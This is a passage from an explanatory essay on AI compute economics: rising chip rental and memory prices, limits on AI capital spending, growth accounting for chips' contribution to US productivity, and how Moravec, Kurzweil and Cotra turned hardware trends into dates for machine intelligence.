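In 2026 the price of renting AI chips rose even as the chips kept improving. Short-notice ("spot") rental prices rose more than 40 per cent from their February low, according to Dwarkesh Patel. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $11 per chip per hour, roughly twice the spot price.

Better chips lower the cost of producing a calculation, but the price also depends on demand for compute. Suppose a new chip costs the same as an old one and does twice as much. If companies could buy as many as they liked, competition would cut the price of a calculation by about half. If the supply chain can deliver only a limited number, customers bid for every available chip, including the old ones. The price can then stay the same or rise, and the owner or maker of the new chip keeps the savings as profit. This is how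 an H100 could rent for more in 2026 than earlier in its life.

AI demand also leaves less memory for phones and laptops, because memory makers use some of the same factories and equipment for HBM and ordinary memory. The price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, according to Alderson. In mid-2026 Semafor reported that memory prices would probably rise another 40 to 50 per cent in the next quarter.

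More expensive memory also raises the cost of AI chips. Memory's share of their component costs rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. If HBM prices rose by half, component costs would rise by about 32 per cent. Components cost the four designers $52 billion in 2025, about a quarter of what buyers spent on AI chips, so chip prices would rise by about 8 per cent if sellers passed on just the extra cost. That is small compared with a yearly gain of 49 per cent in performance per dollar. Higher memory costs alone would not reverse the trend, though shortages and higher profit margins could.

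The 49 per cent trend is therefore most useful for long forecasts, and only if supply eventually catches up with demand.

### Do abler models bid up the price of compute?

Dwarkesh Patel argues that compute will become much more expensive as models improve, because the same chip can generate more revenue when it runs a better model. If an H100 could run an AI software engineer as good as a human, it could earn more than $250,000 a year at current wages, about 15 times what the chip rents for on the spot market.

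He supports the argument with Anthropic's finances. The company's revenue has been growing 10-fold a year while its compute grows only 3-fold, so each unit of compute brings in about 3.3 times as much revenue as a year earlier. He suggests three explanations: higher profit margins, more expensive compute, and a larger share of compute going to customers.

His figures suggest that margins explain most of the increase. He puts Anthropic's margin at 40 per cent in 2025 and probably over 80 per cent for its Fable model in 2026. A dollar spent on running models brings in $1.67 at a 40 per cent margin and $5, three times as much, at an 80 per cent margin. More expensive compute and a larger share for customers would then account for only about a tenth of the increase. The figures are rough, and the 80 per cent may not apply to Anthropic's other models, but Anthropic seems to have kept most of the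 extra value so far.

To repeat the same growth for another year, Anthropic would need a margin of about 94 per cent, which Patel considers implausible. Competition may also keep the margin from rising that high. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. A strong free alternative limits what Anthropic can charge, but it runs on the same kinds of chips. Competition between models could therefore shift profits from AI developers to the owners of compute, which would support Patel's argument.

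The 15-fold figure has a different problem, which is that it comes from valuing millions of new engineers at the wage of existing ones. The world has about 30 million software engineers. If total spending on software work stayed fixed and each H100's worth of compute could do one engineer's job, using all 22 million H100s' worth of chips would cut the value of an engineer's work from $250,000 to about $144,000, still almost nine times the spot rent. If the stock of chips then grew 2.5-fold a year, the value would fall to today's spot rent in a little over three years. Patel would reply that cheaper software creates new uses, so total spending would rise and the high prices would last longer. But most of the world's engineers earn far less than $250,000.

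Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the supply of AI computing power with demand for it. Epoch estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, running a large open-weight model on requests of medium length, could produce 6 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025. If every engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, by Epoch's estimate. Epoch also estimates that supply grows 3.4-fold a year and demand about 10-fold.

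On those trends, demand would overtake supply between about four months and three years after the end of 2025. For the longest requests, which agents often make, supply was only 500 million tokens a second, so the shortage could already have begun. But Blackwell chips make up only about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute, so the true supply is larger. The demand estimate is also weak, because token counts don't show the size of the model behind them. A billion tokens from a small model that summarises search results take far less compute than a billion from a leading model. Epoch AI later found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which would delay the shortage further.

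More capable models are probably raising the price of compute, but the rise in rental prices does not prove it. A memory shortage would also raise them, and measuring from February's low makes the increase look larger. A better test would be to track rental prices as the supply of chips grows. They should stay high if the models' abilities are the cause and fall if the cause is a temporary shortage.

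Epoch AI expects that if prices are high, customers with valuable work will pay more for the best models and others will switch to smaller ones, which improve fast enough to match today's best soon. Patel thinks high prices would also help the leading developers stay ahead, because a new company with no revenue could not afford the chips to catch up.

### How long can spending outgrow the economy?

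Dylan Patel estimated 2026 capital spending at about $600 billion for Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft, and around $1 trillion for the whole supply chain. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) later reported that the four companies planned to spend $725 billion, 77 per cent more than the previous year. Not all of this money goes to AI, and some pays for buildings and power that companies will not use until 2027 or later.

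World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so $1 trillion is about 0.8 per cent of it. If spending keeps growing faster than output, its share must eventually reach some limit:

**years to the limit = ln(limit ÷ current share) ÷ ln(spending growth ÷ output growth)**

The next table assumes that output grows 5 per cent a year in dollars, including inflation. The first growth rate, 1.6-fold a year, matches the rise in AI chip spending in 2025. It also matches the longer-term growth in the largest cloud companies' capital spending, which *The Epoch Brief* reports has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The second is the 77 per cent rise for 2026, and the third is the growth in the cost of training leading models.

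| Limit on AI investment | At 1.6× a year | At 1.77× a year | At 3.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of world output | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 0.7 years |
| 5% of world output | 4.3 years | 3.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 10% of world output | 5.9 years | 4.8 years | 2.1 years |

Starting from $725 billion instead of $1 trillion would add less than a year to any of these figures. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 per cent would add less than two years, so the date depends little on the exact limit.

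Five per cent of world output is a generous limit for AI spending unless AI starts to produce very large revenues. The world invests about a quarter of its output, so AI would take a fifth of all investment, leaving less for housing, roads and other industries. Investors would also need to believe that customers would eventually pay enough to cover the spending. On current trends, spending would reach five per cent around 2030.

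Training costs can grow faster than total spending for only a few years, while each run is still a small part of the total. If a training run cost $1 billion today and costs grew 3.5-fold a year, a run would cost $100 billion in under four years and $1 trillion in five and a half, as much as the whole supply chain invests now.

Chip supply could limit growth before money does. If factories can't keep up after 2027, as Dwarkesh Patel expects, some of the extra spending will raise the price of compute instead of its quantity. Chipmakers are trying to expand, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC alone planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 on new capacity. Epoch AI thinks current trends can continue through 2030. That seems possible for the largest training runs, which can take a growing share of the world's compute,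 but less likely for total supply.

Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, improvements in chips will account for most of the growth in physical compute. With performance per dollar rising 49 per cent a year and budgets rising 5 per cent, compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. A 100-fold increase, which now takes less than three years, would take about ten. A forecaster who extends the recent trend past 2030 has to explain who will pay for it, or why algorithms will improve fast enough to make up for the slower growth in spending.

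## How much economic growth have chips produced?

Economists estimate how much chips have raised growth with growth accounting, which splits an economy's growth into the contributions of its inputs and a remainder:

**output growth = sum of (each input's share of income × its growth) + TFP growth**

US output grew by 2.33 per cent a year from 1997 to 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026). Growth in capital contributed 1.10 percentage points, growth in labour 0.58, and TFP growth the remaining 0.65.

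Chips raise output in two ways. When chipmakers get more computing power out of the same labour, machines and materials, their productivity rises, which raises TFP for the whole economy. When other firms buy the cheaper computers, their workers have more capital to work with, which is called capital deepening. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* (Jorgenson 2004), which updates estimates Jorgenson published in 2001, stresses the distinction between the two. An office that gets more done because it bought more computers raises TFP only if its gains exceed the cost of the computers.

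### Growth from making chips

To find what an industry adds to TFP growth, economists multiply its own productivity growth by its sales as a share of the economy's output. Pillai, whose model of how chip companies adopt new equipment appeared earlier, did this for microprocessors:

| Microprocessors | 1971–1989 | 1990–2000 | 2001–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US output | 0.06% | 0.14% | 0.13% |
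| Productivity growth per year | 28.4% | 50.2% | 22.9% |
| Contribution to TFP growth (percentage points a year) | 0.017 | 0.070 | 0.031 |

For 1971–1989, 0.0006 × 28.4 ≈ 0.017. (The figures for 2001–2008 multiply out to 0.030, because the share is rounded.)

The contributions are small because the industry is small. In the 1990s, microprocessors made up $1.40 of every $1,000 of US output. A 50 per cent improvement on $1.40 is worth 70 cents, or 0.07 per cent of output. An industry that made up 7 per cent of output would add as much by improving 1 per cent a year.

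Chips' contribution to economic growth quadrupled between the first two periods. The industry's share of output rose 2.3-fold and its productivity growth rose 1.8-fold, so the larger share explains more of the increase than faster progress does.

Pillai uses growth in chip performance as a stand-in for productivity growth, and covers only microprocessors, which account for about a fifth of the semiconductor industry's revenue. If all other chips had improved as fast, the contribution in the 1990s would have been five times as large, or 0.35 percentage points a year. That is too high, because some products improved more slowly. At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), Flamm showed that memory prices had also fallen quickly, but that prices of analogue chips and light-emitting diodes had fallen little.

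### Growth from using chips

Using computers as capital adds much more to growth than making microprocessors does. Jorgenson estimates that the services of computers were worth 1.44 per cent of US income in 2002, and that the amount of computer capital in use grew by about 32 per cent a year from 1995 to 2002. Multiplying the two gives a little under half a percentage point of growth a year, several times Pillai's estimate for manufacturing. This is rough because it applies the 2002 share to the whole period.

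Growth accountants weight each kind of capital by what it costs to use for a year, so computers get a large weight relative to their price. Suppose a firm finances everything at 5 per cent a year. If $1,000 of computers lose 35 per cent of their value in a year, they cost the firm $400. A building worth $1,000 that loses 3 per cent costs only $80. The firm would buy the computers only if it expected them to earn five times as much per dollar as the building, so growth accountants give them five times the weight.

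Growth accounting assumes that computers are worth what firms pay for them. If a company buys machines that turn out to be useless, they still count as contributing to growth, and measured TFP falls by the same amount. The method therefore can't show whether firms spent their money well.

Not all of these gains are due to chips. Jorgenson notes that semiconductors make up less than half the cost of a computer, and that computer prices have fallen much more slowly than chip prices. If chips are 40 per cent of the cost and their price halves while nothing else changes, the computer gets only 20 per cent cheaper. The benefit also varies between industries. Flamm found that the chips bought by carmakers had fallen in price much less than those bought by computer makers.

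### Before, during and after the 1990s revival

US productivity growth recovered in the mid-1990s after two slow decades. Jorgenson compares the years before and after 1995. Information technology (IT) here means computers, software and communications equipment.

| United States, yearly averages | 1989–1995 | 1995–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth (percentage points) | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| – from making IT | 0.23 | 0.47 |
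| – from the rest of the economy | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Growth of IT capital in use | 12.6% | 18.3% |

Productivity gains in making IT account for just over half the rise in total factor productivity growth, although IT was less than 4 per cent of output. Jorgenson traces these gains to chips. When the industry moved from a three-year to a two-year product cycle, chip prices fell faster, and computer prices went from falling about 16 per cent a year to falling 31 per cent.

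Firms responded by buying more computers. Capital's contribution to output growth rose by 0.80 percentage points, and IT accounted for more than half of that rise. Using IT therefore added at least 0.40 points to growth, and making it added another 0.24. By Jorgenson's figures, IT thus accounted for at least 0.64 points of the 1.16-point acceleration in output growth, or more than half.

The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel made similar estimates using productivity data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Jorgenson described a consensus, despite differences in data and method, that falling IT prices were the key to the revival. He warned that the faster fall in prices might be temporary. Memory prices had been falling by 60 per cent a year in the late 1990s, and Flamm expected the rate of decline to return to about 40 per cent.

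Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, found that IT still contributed significantly to growth in output per hour after 2004, but less than it had between 1995 and 2004. They projected that output per hour would grow by about 1¾ per cent a year, below the long-run average of 2¼ per cent, but thought continued progress in chips gave growth a reasonable chance of returning to that average.

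In BEA's accounts, capital in the form of computer hardware and communications equipment contributed 0.24 percentage points a year to growth from 1997 to 2021. It contributed only 0.10 points a year from 2021 to 2024, even though the AI boom had begun. Software's contribution rose from 0.19 to 0.29 points between the same periods.

Between 1997 and 2024, the industry that makes computers and electronics, including chips, contributed 0.17 points a year to TFP growth. This was over a quarter of all TFP growth, though the industry produced only about 1.5 per cent of the economy's value added. Hardware capital contributed another 0.22 points a year to economic growth. Making and using hardware therefore account for 0.39 points of the economy's yearly growth of 2.33 per cent, or about a sixth. Software capital, which would be worth little without chips, adds 0.20 points and brings the share to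 about a quarter.

A fair estimate is that between a sixth and a quarter of recent US growth came through chip-based technology. The country might have lost less growth than this without chips, because firms would have invested some of the money in other equipment and engineers would have worked on other problems. It might also have lost more, since growth accounting doesn't count discoveries that scientists made with computers as part of chips' contribution. Those discoveries may appear as TFP growth in other industries.

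### The productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." On Jorgenson's figures, growth in US output per hour fell from 2.93 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.36 per cent between 1973 and 1989, while computers spread through the economy. Economists call this the productivity paradox.

Computers did not produce fast growth in the 1980s partly because they were still a small part of the economy. A contribution of 0.017 percentage points a year, Pillai's figure for microprocessors, would be too small to show up in national statistics. Even in 2002, after the investment boom, IT made up only 3.8 per cent of the US stock of physical capital, as Jorgenson defines it. These small shares can't explain why growth slowed, which must have had another cause, such as the oil shocks of the 1970s.

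Statisticians may also have missed some of the gains. Jorgenson calls software prices "a statistical blind spot". The official price index for custom software gave programmers' wages a weight of 75 per cent, with no allowance for programmers becoming more productive, so it missed much of any improvement. The output of banks, hospitals and other services is also hard to measure.

But mismeasurement explains a slowdown only if it got worse, because a constant error does not affect the change in growth. One BEA study, *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, estimated that counting free media and information funded by advertising and marketing would add 0.04 points a year to US growth from 1929 to 1995, 0.09 from 1995 to 2022, and 0.22 from 2022 to 2025. The error has grown, but before 1995 it was far too small to explain a slowdown of 1.6 points.

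Errors in chip prices matter even less for total output than for the chip industry. Chips that go into American computers are an intermediate product, so national accounts count only the finished computer. If statisticians understate the improvement in chips, they credit too little productivity growth to chipmakers and too much to computer makers, and the two mistakes cancel. Only errors in the prices of computers, or of imported and exported chips, affect the total.

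The third answer is that the benefits are delayed, because a firm that buys computers first has to redesign its work and retrain its staff. Suppose it takes five of its 100 workers off production for two years to do this. Measured output per worker falls by 5 per cent, because the reorganisation isn't counted as output. When the new system works, output rises, with no recorded investment to explain the gain. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Surveys of executives and statistical studies of firms suggested that IT investments took two to five years to have an effect.

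Chad Syverson's *Will history repeat itself?*, a comment on the 2013 paper by Byrne and colleagues, finds that productivity growth in the IT era followed the pattern of electrification, including a slowdown at about the same stage as the one after 2004. Productivity growth sped up again after the slowdown during electrification, but one precedent is weak evidence that it will do so this time. BEA's figures to 2024 show no second acceleration, with TFP growing by 0.66 per cent a year from 1997 to 2021 and by 0.60 per cent a year from 2021 to 2024.

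The 1990s revival fits the idea of delay, and so does research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that firms gained most from IT when they reorganised at the same time. Retailing uses IT heavily, and BEA finds that it made the second-largest contribution to TFP growth, behind computers and electronics. Manufacturing fits less well. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues found in 2014 that IT-intensive manufacturers had shown little sign of faster productivity growth after the late 1990s. Where output per worker did rise faster, output was falling and employment was falling even more.

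Small shares best explain the lack of a visible effect before 1990, since they follow directly from the accounts. Delay helps explain why the benefits were spread over decades, but it is a risky basis for a forecast, because forecasters can use it to excuse any disappointing result unless they say in advance when the gains should appear.

### Testing whether better chips help their users

Growth accounting assumes that better chips help the firms that use them. Economists can test this only if some firms benefit from better chips and others do not. The switch to multicore chips in the mid-2000s created such a difference, because only some programs could use the extra cores. In *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), Neil Thompson used this switch to study firms' productivity.

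Firms that had chosen their software years earlier had no reason to expect the switch, so which firms benefited was largely a matter of chance. If better chips raise productivity, firms whose software suited the new chips should have had faster productivity growth than the rest.

This is a better test than comparing firms that bought many computers with firms that bought few, because successful firms can afford more computers. But firms with unsuitable software may have differed in other ways, such as having older systems. Differences between firms also do not show the effect on the whole economy, because one firm's gain may be a competitor's loss.

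Thompson also worked with Gabriel Manso and Shuning Ge on a study of five fields that depend on computing, including weather forecasting, oil exploration and protein folding. MIT News reports that computing power could explain between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement in these fields. But the improvements needed enormous increases in computing power. Ten times as much made three-day temperature forecasts a third of a degree more accurate. At that rate, an improvement of one degree takes a 1,000-fold increase. If performance per dollar rises 41 per cent a year, a weather service with a fixed budget has to wait almost seven years for each third of a degree.

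### AI investment in 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates of AI's effect on US growth mostly use a different method, which calculates how much of the rise in gross domestic product (GDP) consists of spending on data centres and equipment. This measures the work of building AI systems, whereas growth accounting measures what the equipment adds to production once firms use it.

Spending on imported hardware raises GDP by much less than the amount spent. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. If an American company imports a server for $100,000 and pays local electricians $20,000 to install it, investment rises by $120,000 but GDP rises by only $20,000.

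The most striking figures do not subtract imported equipment. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that the US economy would hardly have grown in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information-processing technology. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond attributes nearly 92 per cent of growth in the same period to AI investment.

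Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by economists at the Federal Reserve, combine spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results for two quarters:

| Contribution to annualised US growth (percentage points) | Before imports | Net imports | After imports |
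|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| January–March 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

Imports offset four-fifths of AI investment's contribution to growth in the first of these two quarters and less than two-fifths in the second. Subtracting imports lowers the average contribution over both quarters from 0.97 percentage points to 0.44. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 per cent in early 2026. AI investment accounted for more than half of that growth before subtracting imports and about a third after.

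These numbers depend on several rough choices. National accounts have no category for AI, so Soto and colleagues include all software and all computers, even ordinary office ones. They also have to guess how imported computers are split between businesses and households. Company accounts don't separate out AI either. Amazon spends more on capital projects than any of its rivals, but servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its physical assets at the end of 2025.

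Goldman Sachs reached a lower figure for a longer period. It estimated that AI had added about 0.1 percentage points a year to officially measured growth since 2022 (Fortune, 2025). Its analysts thought the true figure was about 0.3 points, which they calculated from company revenues after removing price increases and imports.

Subtracting imports correctly measures how much American production the boom has created, but imported chips still add to American output later, as capital, just as chips made at home do. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) describes the boom as a case where each generation of equipment is cheaper and more powerful, but a country has to keep buying new equipment to benefit. In such a case, imports surge before the gains arrive.

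National statistics show little sign of those gains so far. Soto and colleagues group industries by how much AI could affect their work. Output per hour has grown faster in the most exposed group, but it did so before the boom too, and the gap has not clearly widened. BEA reports that from 2021 to 2024, TFP grew faster than average in nine of the 11 industries that use AI most, but it does not claim that AI was the cause. Since many firms still use AI only lightly, a large effect would be surprising. A widening gap between exposed industries and the rest would be better evidence of those gains than another rise in investment.

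### Why fast progress can add little growth

An industry's direct contribution to growth is its rate of progress multiplied by its share of spending. Progress changes that share by making the industry's product cheaper, which leads people to buy more of it. If a 1 per cent fall in price raises purchases by less than 1 per cent, total spending on the product falls, and each further improvement adds less to growth.

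Suppose a good takes 1 per cent of all spending and its price halves every two years. It contributes about 0.35 points of growth a year at the start (1 per cent of 35). After 20 years the price has fallen about 1,000-fold, and the contribution depends on how buyers responded:

| Rise in purchases when the price falls by 1% | Share of spending after 20 years | Yearly contribution to growth by then (percentage points) |
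|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.35 |
| 1.2% | 4% | 1.4 |

The technology improves equally fast in every row, but a small difference in demand, sustained for two decades, changes the technology's effect on growth more than 100-fold.

For much of their history, chips have been nearer the bottom of this table than the top. Microprocessors' share of US output more than doubled between Pillai's first two periods, even as their quality-adjusted prices fell sharply, because people kept finding new uses for them. The share stopped rising after 2000. No good's share can rise indefinitely, and as computing gets cheaper, the work that computers can't do takes up more of total spending.

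Spending on AI chips is still rising fast as a share of world output. Buyers spent about $196 billion on them in 2025, or 0.16 per cent of world output, and performance per dollar was growing by 49 per cent a year. Multiplying that share by that growth rate gives a direct contribution of 0.08 percentage points of growth a year, almost the same as microprocessors added to US growth in the 1990s. If spending reached 2 per cent of world output and the chips were still improving at the same rate, the direct contribution would be about one percentage point a year. That is more than average annual US TFP growth from all sources since 1997, but customers would have to spend 12 times as large a share of their income on AI chips as they did in 2025.

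## How have hardware trends been turned into dates for machine intelligence?

The oldest way to get a date from chip progress is to estimate how much calculation a human brain does, then find the year when a computer that powerful becomes affordable. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Hans Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, and his vision programs did a similar job.

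The retina picks out edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate for the brain of 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

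Moravec checked this estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the 100 million MIPS target, but Moravec thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person. He therefore estimated when that much computing power would cost about $1,000. Computing power at a given cost had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. Robots of the time used 100 MIPS, so reaching the target would take about 20 doublings. Starting in 1998,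 that gives 2018 if each doubling takes 12 months, 2028 if it takes 18 months and 2038 if it takes two years, and Moravec settled on the 2020s.

Hans Moravec expected intelligence to follow the hardware because it had in the past. Programs with 1 MIPS could track a white line, and programs with 100 MIPS could follow a road. Text-reading programs that learned new typefaces from examples appeared only once researchers had about 100 MIPS.

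Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, later set out how his forecasts had changed:

| When he made the forecast | Brain's operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | Around 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
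| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

His estimate of the brain's computing power rose 100-fold, while the budget he thought anyone would spend fell more than a millionfold, so most of the delay came from his lower estimate of spending. In the 2020s, companies started spending billions of dollars on AI, as he had hoped in 1974.

Moravec's hardware forecast was close. An Nvidia H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second and cost $30,000, so $1,000 bought about a third of the computing power he estimated for a human brain. By late 2025, Nvidia's newest chips had raised that to about three-quarters. Both fractions assume that a 16-bit operation counts as one of his instructions.

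### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, yet Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom similarly compared brain estimates with hardware and argued for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033.

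Kurzweil could start from a much larger brain and reach a similar date because he thought progress was speeding up. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. His appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) derives this from two assumptions. Computing power per dollar (*V*) is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers (*W*), and knowledge grows in proportion to *V* times the money spent on computing (*N*):

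*V* = *c*₁*W* and d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*

growth rate of *W* = *c*₁*c*₂*N*

With constant spending, computing power grows exponentially. With exponentially growing spending, the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

Kurzweil's equation is the idea production function with β set to zero, so it assumes that improvements never get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues found that chip research rose 18-fold, which counts against this assumption because the equation implies that the pace of doubling should have risen 18-fold too.

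The acceleration also makes Kurzweil's dates look more certain than they are. He estimated that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10¹⁹ calculations a second, a thousand times more than reproducing what each brain region does. On his curve, needing 1,000 times more computing power delays the date by less than nine years. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the delay is 20 years.

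Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for machine intelligence. He expected the software to come largely from scanning and copying the brain, with microscopic robots doing the scanning by 2030. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly given 2029 as the year when AI will be able to do everything a person can, and 2045 as the year of the "Singularity", when people will merge with far more powerful machines.

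The date he forecast for the hardware has passed. In 2023, $1,000 worth of H100 computing hardware performed about 3 × 10¹³ operations a second, about 600 times fewer than he forecast. Consumer chips and shorter number formats narrow the gap but don't close it.

### Was the trend real?

Ilkka Tuomi challenged the data behind such forecasts in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002). He looked at every processor in Intel's reference guide and found that transistor counts had not doubled at a steady rate. They doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the early Pentium families. If they had doubled every 18 months from 1971, the rate in the popular version of Moore's law, the Pentium 4 of 2000 would have had about 1.4 billion more transistors than its actual 42 million.

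Processor speed did not fit the trend any better. The MIPS ratings of Intel's processors took a little over three years to double, and they did not rise for about three and a half years after 1982. Tuomi added that anyone plotting such a trend has to decide when a chip "arrives". Memory chips reached 16 kilobits in 1976 if judged by when they became available, but perhaps only in 1983 if judged by how many were shipped. A forecaster who can choose between such dates can make almost any trend look steady.

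Kurzweil had answered this before Tuomi published. In his view, transistor counts are the wrong measure because designers also make computers faster by other means, such as starting one instruction before the previous one has finished. He tracked calculation speed per dollar, which had improved through four earlier technologies, from mechanical calculators to separate transistors. Each technology's progress follows an S-shaped curve, and another technology takes over after it flattens out. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

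That is a fair reply to the complaint about transistors, but his dates still depend on the rate. The economist Arnold Kling drew attention to this, noting that Tuomi's data suggest a doubling time closer to three years. Kurzweil's fitted curve has $1,000 buying about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations a second in 2000. From there, a constant doubling time gives these dates:

| Doubling time after 2000 | Year when $1,000 buys 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second |
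|---|---|
| One year | 2023 |
| 18 months | 2034 |
| Two years | 2046 |
| Three years | 2069 |

From Kurzweil's starting point to the H100 in 2023, the doubling time works out at about 20 months. Kurzweil correctly predicted that computing would keep getting cheaper after the old ways of speeding up processors failed, but he also expected the pace to quicken, and it did not.

### Biological anchors

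While Moravec and Kurzweil asked when a computer could run a mind, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how much compute developers would need to train one. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) based her model on several quantities from biology, called anchors, each of which might indicate the compute needed to train transformative AI. She didn't know which anchor was right, so she gave each a probability.

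| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes about as much compute as a brain uses while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The feedback takes hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The feedback takes weeks to years | 15% |
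| Genome | The model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and slow feedback | 10% |
| Evolution | It takes as much compute as all animal brains have used since neurons evolved | 10% |

The weights add up to 90 per cent. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains the other 10 per cent as an allowance for all the anchors being much too low.

Cotra's two extreme anchors are simple to calculate. Her central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a lifetime comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. For evolution, she estimated that all the nervous systems alive at any one time perform around 10²⁵ FLOP a second in total, which comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds.

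The neural-network anchors use a formula:

**training compute = FLOP per second to run the model × seconds per example × number of examples**

Cotra assumed that a model would need ten times as much compute as the brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. Training it on 10¹⁵ examples lasting a second each would take 10³¹ FLOP. If feedback came only after an hour of work, the same number of examples would take almost 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The training estimate therefore depends as much on how quickly a model gets feedback as on how much compute the brain uses.

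To get a date, Cotra projected how much compute the largest training run could use each year, and how much algorithmic progress would reduce the compute required. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the probability that the required compute is no more than developers can afford by that year. According to Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors*, this gave a probability of 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

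### One anchor, worked through to a year

The genome anchor is about 10³³ FLOP with 2020 methods. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought around 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and the budget to double every two years after that until it reached 1 per cent of US output. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute requirement every two to three years. The table uses three years.

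| | 2025 | 2033 | 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | $16 billion | $256 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Physical compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁸ | 9 × 10³⁰ |
| Algorithmic progress since 2020 | 3.2× | 20× | 128× |
| Effective compute (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 1.1 × 10³³ |

So if the genome anchor is right, transformative AI arrives in about 2041.

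Effective compute grows 2.35-fold a year on these assumptions, so a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than three years. But the evolution anchor is 17 factors of ten higher than the lifetime anchor, a gap that would take 46 years to close even if growth never slowed. Cotra also capped each trend, limiting the improvement in hardware to a millionfold. Even with that improvement, a 100,000-fold gain from algorithms and a budget of $2 trillion in 2100, developers would fall short of the evolution anchor.

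### How the assumptions held up

| | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run in 2025 | About 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
| Growth in performance per dollar | 32% a year | 41% a year for Nvidia's chips since 2007, 49% for all AI chips since 2023 |
| Growth in spending on the largest runs | 41% a year after 2025 | 3.5-fold a year since 2020 |
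| Algorithmic progress | 26–41% a year | 70–200% a year |

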